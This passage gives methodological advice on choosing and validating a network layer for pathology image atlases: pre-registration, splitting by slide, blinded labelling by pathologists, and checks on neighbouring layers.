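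Researchers should fix the criterion, the candidate layers, the token, the reading point within the block and the numbering before anyone looks at the atlases. It also helps to decide in advance how to break ties, for example by taking the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the best. In the invented table, with a standard error of 0.05 for each kappa, that rule would select layer 12 instead of 16.

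The researcher then chooses the layer using one set of images and reports results on another. The two sets should not share slides. The colorectal collection contains 100,000 images from only 86 slides, so a random split by image would put very similar tissue in both sets. Splitting the slides into two halves would leave about 50,000 images in each. A 10 by 10 grid would then have about 500 images per cell on average, which should be plenty for stable averages. Gustav and colleagues reserved a separate collection of about 7,000 colorectal images for external testing, which could be used to build a smaller final atlas.

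To choose a layer, the researcher would have pathologists label a random sample of cells from each candidate layer, mixed together so that they don't know which layer a picture comes from. Otherwise, someone who expects the middle layers to be best may try harder with those pictures. The researcher would then make a new atlas of the chosen layer from the reserved slides and have pathologists label it. The main result should come only from this second round. Different pathologists would be preferable for it, since the first group may have learned to recognise artefacts in the generated pictures.

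Researchers should also report results for the layers next to the chosen one. If kappa is 0.56, 0.58 and 0.57 at layers 13, 14 and 15, the exact choice hardly matters, and neither does the uncertainty about whether layer 14 is the fourteenth or fifteenth block. If the values were 0.41, 0.58 and 0.43, the peak would look suspicious, because neighbouring blocks share so much of their content. It could come from a lucky t-SNE layout, which researchers could test by repeating the projection with other random starts. Testing a few more distant layers, such as 8 and 20, would show whether the result holds beyond the middle layers.

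For the cancer atlases, the researcher would repeat the layer selection on cancer images or show results for both data sets across the same range of layers. If readers agreed less about cancers than about tissues at every layer, the difference could not be due to choosing layer 14. If the gap shrank in later layers, part of the reported drop in agreement would have come from using tissue images to choose the layer.
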